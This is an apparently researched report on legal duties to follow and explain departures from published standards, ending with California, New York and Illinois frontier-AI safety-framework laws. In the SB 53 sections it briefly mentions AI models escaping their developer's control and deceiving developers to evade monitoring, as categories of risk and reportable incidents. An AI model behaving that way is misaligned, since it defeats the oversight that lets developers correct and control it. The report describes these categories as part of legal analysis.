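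The largest case concerned Facebook. In 2011 the FTC alleged, among other things, that when users limited their posts to friends, the apps their friends used could still access their information. Facebook settled, and the resulting 2012 order prohibited it from misrepresenting its privacy practices. The FTC later concluded that Facebook had broken the order, partly by continuing to share friends' data with apps. In July 2019 the company agreed to pay a $5 billion civil penalty, about 9% of its 2018 revenue.

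A new 20-year order required Facebook to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch and to record its decisions. It also created an independent privacy committee of the board, provided for regular outside assessments, and required Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, to certify compliance personally. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it would not change how the company made its money.

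Facebook paid so much because it had broken an FTC order. The FTC generally cannot impose a civil penalty for a first deception unless the company has also broken a specific rule or ignored a formal warning about the practice. In 2021 the Supreme Court stopped the agency from using one common type of lawsuit to recover consumers' money. A first case therefore tends to produce an order, and large penalties become possible if the company disobeys it.

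On 30 September 2026 a senior official confirmed that the FTC was investigating AI developers for possible unfair or deceptive acts, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that on 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, which would let the FTC compare what the companies told people with what they did. Curi's unnamed source also said that the agency planned to make senior executives testify. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, noted that at the start of October the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation. A demand for documents does not imply that it has.

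Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI under state consumer protection laws on the day the FTC sent its demands.

### California's Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and a claimant needs to prove only one of the three.

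A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, and the claimant can often rely on that law even if it gives him no right to sue. The other law may be a statute that requires a company to follow its own published text. For example, another California statute makes it illegal for a website operator to breach its posted privacy policy either knowingly and wilfully or negligently and materially. Such a breach can count as an unlawful practice.

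California courts have not settled what "unfair" means in consumer cases. Some weigh the harm to consumers against the company's reasons for the practice. Others require the practice to conflict with a policy found in a specific constitutional provision, statute or regulation. A third group uses a version of the FTC's test, under which a practice is unfair if it causes consumers a substantial injury that they could not reasonably have avoided and that its benefits do not outweigh. A company that departs from its criteria without breaking any law is safest under the second approach.

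A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive members of the public. Unlike ordinary fraud, this does not require proof that the company knew its statement was false. In the 1990s, Nike responded to criticism of working conditions at its Asian suppliers with press releases and letters to universities saying that its code of conduct protected the workers. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued Nike, claiming that these statements were false. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held by four votes to three that they were commercial speech, which the state may penalise if it is false or misleading. Nike settled the next year and paid $1.5 million to a labour-monitoring group, so no court decided whether the statements were true.

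Kasky could not bring that case today, because he did not claim to have lost anything. In 2004 California's voters restricted private claims to people who have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. Someone who bought a product because of a false safety claim may qualify, but a neighbour who is only worried does not. Private claimants can recover what they paid and get an injunction (a court order to stop the practice), but they cannot get damages. The state's attorney general and some local prosecutors can sue without showing a loss, and can seek up to $2,500 for each violation.

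### Investors

In the United States, people who bought or sold a company's securities can sue the company if it misled them. They must show that it made a false or misleading statement on a matter important to investors, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that they relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Courts usually presume reliance when the shares trade on an efficient market. Claims based on a general code of conduct fail most often.

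Hewlett-Packard strengthened its ethics code after it emerged in 2006 that the company had hired detectives to spy on directors, employees and journalists. Its chief executive, Mark Hurd, publicly promoted the company's high standards. He resigned in 2010 after an internal investigation concluded that he had broken the code, and the share price fell. Shareholders sued, but in *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017) the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their claim. The court called the statements "transparently aspirational", as quoted in the law firm A&O Shearman's *Ninth Circuit Dismisses Securities Class Action* (2017). A code describes how people ought to behave, and publishing one does not imply that everybody obeys it. The judges feared that any other view would turn all corporate wrongdoing into securities fraud.

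The law firm Pomerantz, which represents investors, disagrees. In *Misrepresentations About Company Ethics Policies Should Be Actionable*, it argues that a company should be liable for lying to investors about following its ethical standards, because ethical lapses have caused many corporate scandals. The argument is strongest when an executive says the company is following a rule while knowing it is not. It is weaker when a code only tells staff what to do, and US disclosure rules on ethics codes and waivers leave companies little choice but to publish one.

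*Singh v. Cigna* (2019) concerned a health insurer that had told investors it had "established policies and procedures" to comply with the rules of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. In 2016 the government barred Cigna from enrolling new Medicare customers because of serious failures. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that the statements were too generic for an investor to rely on and called the claim a "creative attempt to recast corporate mismanagement as securities fraud".

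The same court had reached the opposite result in *Meyer v. JinkoSolar* (2014). The Chinese solar company had described its pollution control equipment and environmental teams on duty 24 hours a day when it sold shares to the public. Investors alleged that the equipment was already failing to prevent serious pollution. The court let the claim proceed because those details would reassure an investor that the company was controlling its pollution. Published figures can also reassure investors. After an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, investors alleged that the company had published false accident rates. A trial court refused to dismiss the claim, and the case later settled for $265 million.

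Calling a safety assessment an opinion does not always protect a company from a claim that it misled investors. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a case about documents for a sale of shares, the Supreme Court held that an opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about how he formed it. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Similarly, a developer that tells investors it has judged a model's risks acceptable may mislead them if it skipped the tests a reader would expect it to have based that judgement on.

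Promises about the future are harder to challenge. If a company promises to pause if tests reveal a danger, but later carries on despite one, that alone does not make the promise false. Investors have to show that the company did not intend to pause when it made the promise, or that it repeated the promise after deciding not to pause. US law also protects many forecasts and statements of plans by listed companies if they come with meaningful warnings.

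### Online platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer than the other laws described here to treating companies like public bodies. Under Article 14, online services must clearly explain in their terms how they restrict users' content, including how they use algorithms and human reviewers, and must tell users about significant changes to those terms. They can still choose strict rules, but they must enforce them in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner" and take account of users' fundamental rights.

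Article 17 also requires a service that hosts users' content to give reasons when it removes a post, makes it less visible, stops payments or suspends an account. The service must identify the facts and the law or term it relied on, and explain why the content breached that law or term. It must also disclose any use of automation and tell the user how to challenge the decision. It need not give reasons when the content is high-volume, deceptive and commercial, such as spam.

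Users of all but the smallest platforms can complain to the platform and then take the dispute to an independent body, whose decision binds neither side. They can also go to a national regulator or to court. The European Commission supervises the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, made the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, harder to find and did not tell him. When he asked why, X gave him only general answers. In an early ruling in 2024, the Amsterdam District Court held that X had broken its contract with him and had breached Article 17 by failing to give specific reasons.

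The Commission has moved more slowly on these two articles. In April 2024 it began investigating whether Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had been open enough with users about showing them less political content. In October 2025 it reached a preliminary view that Meta's appeals system was inadequate because users could not explain their side or submit evidence. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was imposed under other articles, for a misleading verification badge, a poor advertising database and obstacles to researchers.

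The Act covers a platform's decisions about its users' content and accounts. It does not give anyone a right to reasons when a company releases a product that breaches the company's own safety criteria.

### Five sentences and the routes they open

Suppose an AI company publishes one of the sentences below and then releases a model that its own tests placed above level X, or that it never tested. The table shows how useful each sentence would be to a claimant under US law.

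| Published sentence | Contract | Deception | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We value safety." | No | No | No |
| "We aim to test every model before release." | Very unlikely | Only if the company had no such aim | Only if it knew it had no such aim |
| "We test every model before release." | Only if part of an agreement | Yes, if it released a model untested | Yes, if it knew the sentence was false and investors cared |
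| "We tested this model and it is below level X." | Only if part of an agreement | Yes, if it did no test or got a different result | Yes, on the same conditions |
| "We will not release a model above level X." | Yes, if part of an agreement and still in force | Yes, if it never meant the promise or kept publishing it after deciding otherwise | Yes, if it knew this and investors cared |

"We value safety" is useless to a claimant because no decision could prove it false. "We aim to test every model" is little better, because a company can have an aim and fail to achieve it. But a series of untested releases would be evidence that the company never had that aim.

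Outside a contract, the fourth sentence is easier to sue on than the fifth, even though the fifth sounds like the strongest commitment. A claimant can disprove the fourth with a single test report, but a claim based on the fifth requires evidence of what the company intended and when it changed its mind. Emails showing that executives had approved the release while the promise was still on the website would be enough. If the company had openly withdrawn the promise a month earlier, a claim would be much harder, except for customers who had already paid because of the promise.

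The fifth sentence is the most valuable one to include in a contract. A hospital that buys access to the company's models could have it written into the agreement, with a right to leave or claim compensation if the company breaks it. The hospital's patients usually could not enforce that term. If they had never paid the company, they would also have no claim for deception, and would have to rely on the FTC or a state attorney general to take up the case.

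## What an adequate explanation contains, and whether duties to explain work

Companies can usually depart from their published standards without saying why, but a few rules require an explanation to investors, a minister or another regulator. These readers normally cannot set the decision aside as a court can, so how well such a rule works depends heavily on what it requires the explanation to contain.

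### Four duties to explain

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, publishes the UK Corporate Governance Code, which sets standards for the boards of listed companies. Companies must apply the Code's broad principles, but may replace its detailed provisions with other arrangements. One of these provisions, Provision 9, is that the chair of the board should be independent when first appointed. The UK's listing rules require each company to identify the provisions it did not follow, for what period, and why. Nobody has to approve the reasons, although shareholders who find them weak can vote against the directors or sell their shares.

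The FRC's *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting* (2026) says a good explanation should be clear and persuasive. It should give the background, justify the arrangement the company chose instead of complying, describe any risks and how the company is reducing them, and state whether and when the company will comply. More detail is helpful when the departure has no end date. A company can easily explain why it is short of independent directors if one resigned without notice, but a board that keeps its chair for more than nine years should set out the criteria it used to decide that this was right.

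The FRC also collected poor explanations for departing from Provision 9. One company's directors wrote only that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively". Any board could write this about its chair, and it doesn't explain why the chair was not independent, whether an independent candidate might have had the same skills, or what the board has done to make sure someone challenges the chair.

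Section 161 of Germany's Stock Corporation Act requires the management and supervisory boards of a listed company to declare each year whether the company has followed and is following the recommendations of the German Corporate Governance Code, and to list and explain any exceptions. The boards have had to make this declaration since 2002, but have had to give reasons for exceptions only since 2009. They must also correct the declaration if the company's practice changes during the year.

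In Germany, a company may lawfully depart from a recommendation, but falsely declaring that it followed the recommendation can have legal consequences. Deutsche Bank had declared that it followed a recommendation to tell shareholders about conflicts of interest on its supervisory board, but it did not report one connected with a lawsuit by the media owner Leo Kirch. In 2009 the Federal Court of Justice held that a declaration that was wrong on an important point could invalidate the shareholders' vote approving the boards' conduct. The bank could have avoided this by declaring that it did not follow the recommendation.

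Section 406 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is weaker because it requires a company to disclose a waiver of its ethics code but not to give a reason for it. Congress passed the Act after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose board had set aside its ethics code so that the finance chief could run partnerships that traded with the company. Under Section 406, a company without an ethics code for its senior financial officers must explain why it has none. If it has a code and waives it for one of them, it must disclose the officer's name and the date and nature of the waiver within four business days. A company can avoid this disclosure by writing its code to permit any conflict of interest that the board approves, since an approved conflict is then not a departure from the code.

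Regulators sometimes owe explanations to each other. Three European Union authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, issue guidelines to national regulators. Within two months, each national regulator must confirm whether it complies or intends to comply and, if not, give its reasons. The European authority must publish any non-compliance but can choose whether to publish the reasons. In 2016, when the United Kingdom was still a member, its regulators announced that they would follow the banking authority's guidelines on pay except for the requirement to apply the EU's limit on bonuses to every firm. They thought smaller firms should be exempt. Because the explanation identified the one requirement they would not follow, banks knew which rules applied to them.

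### The Bank of England's open letters

The British government sets an inflation target of 2%, and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates to meet it. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the Governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor, the finance minister. The government renewed the target and this duty in October 2026, according to ABC Money's *Healey keeps Bank of England’s 2% inflation target* (2026).

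The letters are a good test of duties to explain, because a numerical threshold triggers them and a published list sets out what they must contain. However, missing the inflation target is not a departure in the sense used so far, because the committee only partly controls inflation.

In February 2026 inflation was 3.0%, exactly one point above the target, so the Governor, Andrew Bailey, did not have to write an open letter. In March it was 3.3%, 1.3 points above the target, so he had to. The statisticians published the March figure on 22 April, and Bailey (2026) sent his letter on 30 April. HM Treasury's *HMT open letters* lists five things that a letter should set out. The table compares them with what Bailey wrote.

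| Required content | What the April 2026 letter contained | How well it met the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Why inflation missed the target, and the outlook | War in the Middle East had raised fuel prices; petrol rose from 130p to about 157p a litre; services inflation was 4.5%; Bank staff expected overall inflation of 3.1% in the second quarter and 3.3% in the third | Fully, with figures that readers can check later |
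| What the committee is doing | It kept its interest rate at 3.75% and stood ready to act | Clear about the decision, but brief on why it was the right one |
| The period over which inflation should return to 2% | "In the medium term" | No date or range of dates |
| The trade-off between inflation and economic output | A general aim of sustaining growth and employment, and a remark that a weak economy would limit further price rises | Not set out as a trade-off |
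| How this meets the government's objectives | A restatement of the committee's statutory objectives | In general terms only |

Bailey's letter explained events outside the Bank's control in much more detail than the committee's own choices. It left out the trade-off behind those choices, which he could have stated in one sentence. A month later he told an audience in Reykjavik that "tolerating temporarily above target inflation" was appropriate to support a weak economy, as The Independent's *Bank of England can tolerate inflation above 2% target, says Bailey* (2026) reported.

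Nobody could predict how long the war would keep energy prices high, so a firm date from Bailey would have been a guess. But he could have given a rough date for each of the three energy-price scenarios in the Bank's latest Monetary Policy Report, which his letter referred to. Readers could then have judged later whether the committee had kept to its plan.

The Bank of England's (2021) letter, written when inflation had fallen to 0.4%, opened by listing the required points. The April 2026 letter instead referred to "other considerations required by the MPC's remit", so readers have to find the list elsewhere to see which points are missing.

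The Chancellor's reply, HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026), has the same date as the letter and acknowledges the Bank's forecast. A quick, polite reply provides little scrutiny, though the Governor must write again after three months if inflation is still outside the range. Inflation later fell below 3% but reached 3.1% in August, according to The Business Times' *UK inflation rises to five-month high before BOE decision*. The Bank of England's *Exchange of letters between the Governor and the Chancellor regarding CPI Inflation* (2026) followed in September.

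It is hard to tell whether the letters improve monetary policy. ABC Money's *Bank of England tells MPs independence should stay but machinery can improve* (2026) reports that in 1998 the economist Charlie Bean estimated that inflation would be outside the range perhaps 40% to 60% of the time, but the first letter took ten years to come. The Standard's *BoE's Bailey says high energy prices make it harder* reports that, more recently, inflation was above 2% in all but three months of a five-year period. Neither record proves much about the letters, because energy prices and other shocks affect inflation whether or not anyone has to explain it.

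The letters do have one clear advantage over the Corporate Governance Code, which relies on companies to report their own departures. Official statistics show when the Governor owes an explanation, so he cannot avoid one by not mentioning the problem.

### Whether explanations contain real reasons

Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud studied 245 non-financial UK companies from 1998 to 2004 in *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2010). They recorded which provisions of the code each company followed and classified its explanations for not following the rest. Compliance rose over the period, but companies that departed from the code often gave standard explanations that revealed little about their circumstances. The study is good evidence that companies can meet a duty to explain with stock phrases for years. It examined only what companies wrote, so it cannot show whether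 their boards had thought carefully about the departures.

In a related paper, *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All* (2007), Arcot and Bruno found that companies that departed from the code for reasons specific to their circumstances performed better than the others, including those that complied in full. This suggests that investors should not treat every departure as a bad sign. But it does not show that explaining improved the companies' performance, since well-run companies may write better explanations.

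The FRC's November 2025 review of 100 companies was more favourable. It found that companies reporting departures were increasingly giving clear explanations that fitted their circumstances (FRC, 2025). The most common departures concerned audit committees and the independence and tenure of chairs, according to GRC Report's *Financial Reporting Council Review Points to More Transparent UK Governance Reporting*. An earlier review had found that explanations were often unclear and that many companies used generic language, according to The Accountant's *Strides made in corporate governance reporting*. Some improvement is plausible, because the FRC had been publishing advice and examples for years. However, the FRC was assessing the success of its own code, and it too was judging the written explanations.

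A review of explanations also misses companies that do not disclose their departures. The FRC's 2026 guidance reports that several companies claimed full compliance when they had clearly departed from at least one provision. Because these companies did not explain those departures, the omissions would not lower the average quality of the explanations reviewed.

The FRC (2026) blames a culture in which investors and their advisers are suspicious of any departure, so companies declare full compliance even when another arrangement would suit them better. The firm in the pause example had a similar incentive to stay silent. For duties to explain to work, readers must also be able to tell good explanations from bad ones, and investors have not always done so. Iain MacNeil and Xiao Li, in *Comply or Explain* (2006), found signs that shareholders tolerated persistent departures from the UK code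 when a company was performing well financially, which would make the quality of its explanation largely irrelevant.

### Whether the duty changes decisions

Federal sentencing in the United States provides much more data. For each offender, the judge calculates a recommended range, such as 41 to 51 months in prison, from the seriousness of the crime and the offender's record. A judge who chooses a sentence outside the range must state the specific reason in court and in writing.

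The ranges were largely binding until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory in *United States v. Booker*. Judges had to give reasons for going outside the range both before and after, so comparing the two periods gives some idea of how much the duty to explain restrains them on its own. According to the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, 72% of sentences were within the range in roughly the first nine months of fiscal year 2004. By 2014 the share was 46%. Over the next ten years it stayed between about 40% and 52%, partly depending on the mix of crimes.

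Many of the lower sentences came at the prosecution's request, often because the offender had helped investigators. But the share of sentences that fell below the range without such a request also rose, from about 5% in 2004 to about 21% in 2014. Crystal Yang's *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014) found, from the records of almost 400,000 defendants, that differences between judges had roughly doubled since the guidelines became advisory. The duty to give reasons evidently did not keep judges as close to the guidelines, or to each other, as binding ranges had.

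The duty may still have had an effect. Every group of judges was subject to it, so the figures cannot show how judges would have sentenced without it. The sentences did not necessarily become worse, because a judge who goes below the range may be correcting a guideline that is too harsh for the case. Appeals courts also became more deferential after 2005, so judges had less reason to fear that a higher court would reject their explanation.

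The written reasons can be as uninformative as the ones companies give. Judges tick boxes on a form, and the most common entries include the offender's "history and characteristics", a statutory phrase that could apply to anybody. The form goes to the Sentencing Commission but is not public. Anyone who wants to know why a particular offender received 24 months may learn more from the hearing transcript.

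A duty to explain can discourage agency officials from making justified departures. For *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), the legal scholar Nicholas Parrillo interviewed 135 people in US agencies, industries and campaign groups to find out why officials so often treat non-binding guidance as binding. Interviewees told him that an exception for one company leads competitors to demand the same treatment or allege favouritism. Considering a request also takes time, and officials may have to persuade their superiors. Following the guidance avoids this work, so busy officials have good reason to refuse requests for exceptions.

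Parrillo nevertheless favours giving written reasons for departures and making them available to others. An official can then apply the same reasoning to the next company in the same position, which answers the charge of favouritism. But each departure then takes more work, so an understaffed agency may grant fewer. Unlike sentencing statistics, his interviews can reveal such motives. However, he did not choose the interviewees at random, so the study cannot show how often officials refuse justified requests.

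### When having to explain improves thinking

Experiments can isolate the effect of having to explain, because researchers decide at random who must do it. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that having to explain makes people think more carefully and self-critically only under particular conditions. People must learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience. They must not know what the audience thinks, and they must believe that it is well informed, wants accuracy, cares about how they reach their decision, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

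An experiment that Tetlock published in 1983 shows that timing matters. Participants read evidence from a criminal case, in different orders, and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they had read first. People who were told before reading that they would have to justify their verdict avoided this mistake, but telling people only after they had read the evidence did not help.

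People who already know what their audience thinks tend to adopt a view it will like. Once they have committed to a decision, they look for arguments to defend it. Having to explain can even make judgements worse, because some people give weight to irrelevant details to appear thorough.

Most participants in these experiments were students who wrote their own justifications for decisions with little at stake. A company may have lawyers to write its explanation and a lot of money at stake. We therefore cannot predict from the experiments how much a reporting rule would improve a board's decisions. But they do suggest why annual reports are a poor way to improve them. The board often writes its explanation months after the decision, for investors whose preferences it knows. A rule that required a draft explanation before the board voted would be closer to the conditions in which accountability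 helped.

### A checklist for judging an explanation

Suppose that, under the research funder's published criteria, three outside reviewers score every application. In the June round, the funder decides twelve applications with only two scores each. The table contrasts an inadequate explanation with an adequate one.

| What to look for | Inadequate | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| The criterion | "Our usual review standards" | "Section 4 of our criteria of 1 March, which requires three outside scores" |
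| An admission of the departure | "We adapted our process" | "We decided twelve applications on two scores, which section 4 does not allow" |
| A reason specific to the case | "Operational needs required flexibility" | "A reviewer fell ill on 2 June, and we found no qualified replacement before the decision date of 15 June" |
| A substitute safeguard | "We remain committed to rigour" | "A fourth expert read every application within five points of the pass mark" |
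| An end date | "For the time being" | "This applied to the June round only; three reviewers will score every application in September" |
| The person who approved it | "Management agreed" | "The director approved it on 5 June, before the panel met" |

The reason is the hardest item to judge. A useful test is whether the same sentence could defend a completely different departure. "Operational needs" could excuse using one reviewer, or none, whereas the illness of one reviewer explains only why a score was missing. The reader should also ask whether the organisation considered obvious alternatives, such as postponing the decisions by a week.

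The substitute safeguard should address the risk that the original criterion was meant to reduce. A third reviewer protects applicants from one unusually harsh or generous score. The fourth expert does this for applications near the pass mark, but not for a good application that one harsh reviewer has pushed ten points below it. The funder's safeguard is therefore only partly adequate, and a candid funder would say so in its explanation.

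Some departures have no end date because they consist of a single decision, such as rejecting one application that scored 74. The organisation should then state whether it will treat similar cases the same way in future. If it will, it should consider amending the criteria.

The approver's name shows whether someone with authority made the decision, and the date shows whether the reason existed at the time. Courts also look for both when they review public bodies. A 2014 European Commission recommendation similarly advises companies to describe how they decided to depart from a governance code. If the approver stood to gain from the departure, a reader has reason to look for a second approval from someone who did not.

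An organisation can satisfy every item with false statements, so the reader should check at least one fact against an independent record, such as the date in the minutes or the reviewer's own account. If the explanation does not name the criterion or admit the departure, the reader should ask the organisation to do so before debating the reason. Otherwise the organisation can later claim that it was describing its ordinary practice and had nothing to explain.

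## Laws that make AI developers follow the safety frameworks they write

Under general law, hardly anyone can act against an AI company merely for departing from its own safety framework. California changed this for the largest developers on 1 January 2026, when its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) began requiring them to write, publish and comply with a framework. New York and Illinois have since passed laws with much of the same wording, and the European Union has created a similar duty by different means.

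SB 53 followed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The earlier bill would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down completely, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Opponents also won concessions on SB 53. Legislators dropped a plan for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a legislative analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

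### Whom SB 53 covers

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later training counts towards the total, so the Act applies if a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to build a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ to improve it (1.1 × 10²⁶ in total).

Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers need a framework. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each frontier model they release, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. A frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2026 becomes a large developer in 2027.

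The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the Act defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

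A developer may also publish safety promises that go beyond the framework the law requires, which can make it unclear which document is legally binding. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and continued to treat its older Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Someone who finds that a developer has broken a safety promise should therefore first check whether the promise is in the document the developer presents as its SB 53 framework.

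### The duty to comply

Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. "Implement" and "comply with" probably cover different failures. A developer that promises outside testing but never arranges any has not implemented its framework, while one that has outside testers but releases a model without waiting for them has not complied with it.

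The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased models from theft, and the risks of using its models inside the company. It must also describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house.

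The Act does not set any of the thresholds. According to the Assembly committee, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Suppose one developer writes, "We will not release a model if novices who use it complete more than 20% of the steps needed to make a known pathogen," and another writes, "We consider biological risk carefully before each release." Both have described an approach, but if each then releases a model that helps novices complete 35% of the steps, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't.

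The duty resembles the Accardi principle, because it makes an organisation follow a text it was free to write differently. The duty is also strict, so the Attorney General does not have to prove that the developer meant to depart from its framework, that it misled anyone, or that the departure caused harm. The Act does not excuse departures made for a good reason. A developer that wants to be able to depart from its framework in an emergency must write an exception into it or amend it.

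### Amendments

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it materially modifies the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The Act does not define "material" or set a standard for the justification. "We have updated our approach in light of experience" might satisfy the section's wording, although it would fail every item of the checklist for explanations. But a developer would now be breaking the law if it made a material change of the kind Zhu found in some of the replaced documents and published no justification.

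The 30-day deadline for publishing an amendment creates a timing problem. Suppose a developer weakens a threshold on 1 June, releases a model on 2 June that the old threshold would have blocked, and publishes the new framework with a justification on 30 June. It has met the deadline, but whether the release complied with the framework depends on which version was in force on 2 June. The developer would argue that the new version was, because it had already adopted it. The Attorney General could answer that the old version still applied, because the Act requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes. Although the text doesn't settle the point, the second reading is better, because otherwise a developer could avoid any threshold by changing it internally and justifying the change four weeks later.

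### False statements and redactions

A large developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it has implemented or complied with its framework. No frontier developer, whatever its size, may make such a statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. The Act excuses a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances.

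This exception protects only statements. Suppose one team at a developer skips a test that the developer's framework requires and marks it as done. The people writing the system card check the records and report that every required test was completed. Their statement may be excusable, but the developer still failed to comply with its framework. Its good faith could only reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

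With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outsiders took part, and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework. The developer may put these summaries in the system card. The Act does not specifically require it to list the steps it failed to take. Leaving them out could still be unlawful if that makes the rest of the report misleading, for example, if the developer describes four completed tests in a way that suggests there were only four to do.

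Developers may redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A developer could therefore black out the number in a threshold, and outsiders could not compare a test result with it. The Attorney General could seek the full text in a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect a departure.

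That reason may well have to come from an employee. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe that their employer has broken the Act and report it to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Legislators removed protection for contractors when they narrowed the bill.

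Incident reports are less likely to reveal a departure, because a developer that skips a test has nothing to report if no reportable incident follows. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but most kinds of incident on the Act's list involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

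### Who can enforce the Act

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows only the Attorney General to sue for the Act's penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. The penalties apply when a developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The section does not give courts the power to stop a release.

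California's Unfair Competition Law may offer another way to enforce a developer's framework, because SB 53 provides that it does not limit remedies under existing law. A local prosecutor, or a customer who lost money because the developer departed from its framework, might therefore sue over the departure as an unlawful business practice. The developer would argue that legislators gave enforcement to one official, but that provision expressly covers only the Act's own penalties, so the argument is not conclusive. Critics have already accused developers of breaching SB 53, but the Act is new and these questions remain open.

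### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original version required developers to specify their protections against critical harm, detail their testing procedures and name senior staff responsible for compliance. It also banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments and had signed them by 27 March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

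The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It repeats California's duties to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework, and to justify a material modification within 30 days. But it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles the ten subjects. A court could therefore penalise a developer for having a vague framework, such as one that says only "We consider biological risk carefully", as well as for departing from its framework.

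New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the Act. The office can make regulations, including further reporting and publication requirements. It could use this power to make developers report departures from their frameworks, which neither state's statute expressly requires. New York gives developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, while California gives them 15 days. The New York Act has no whistleblower rules of its own, so the office may get less information from insiders.

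Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Senate had approved the bill by 52 votes to 5, and the House then passed it by 110 to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Parts of the Act take effect in January 2027, but the duties to follow a framework and commission an annual audit begin on 1 January 2028.

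Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the section that requires it, among other duties, to follow its safety framework, so a departure from the framework counts as a deviation from that section. The auditor must describe and explain each material deviation, give the rationale for it, and recommend any improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

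No other US state law yet requires anyone to write down how a developer departed from its framework and why. But the auditor may be recording the rationale up to a year after the decision, when the developer has had time to improve on it. A good auditor would ask for documents from the time of the decision, and the Act lets auditors see all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted ones. The auditor also reports only "material" deviations. And the Act does not define the "internal controls" that auditors must assess, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out, so two auditors could examine quite different things.

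The Illinois Attorney General can ask to see the audit report, but the developer may redact it first. If the Attorney General suspects that the redactions hide the most important material, the office may have to sue to find out. It is also unclear how independent auditors can be when developers choose and pay them, although the Act bars auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other and bans payment that depends on the audit's result.

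### The European Union

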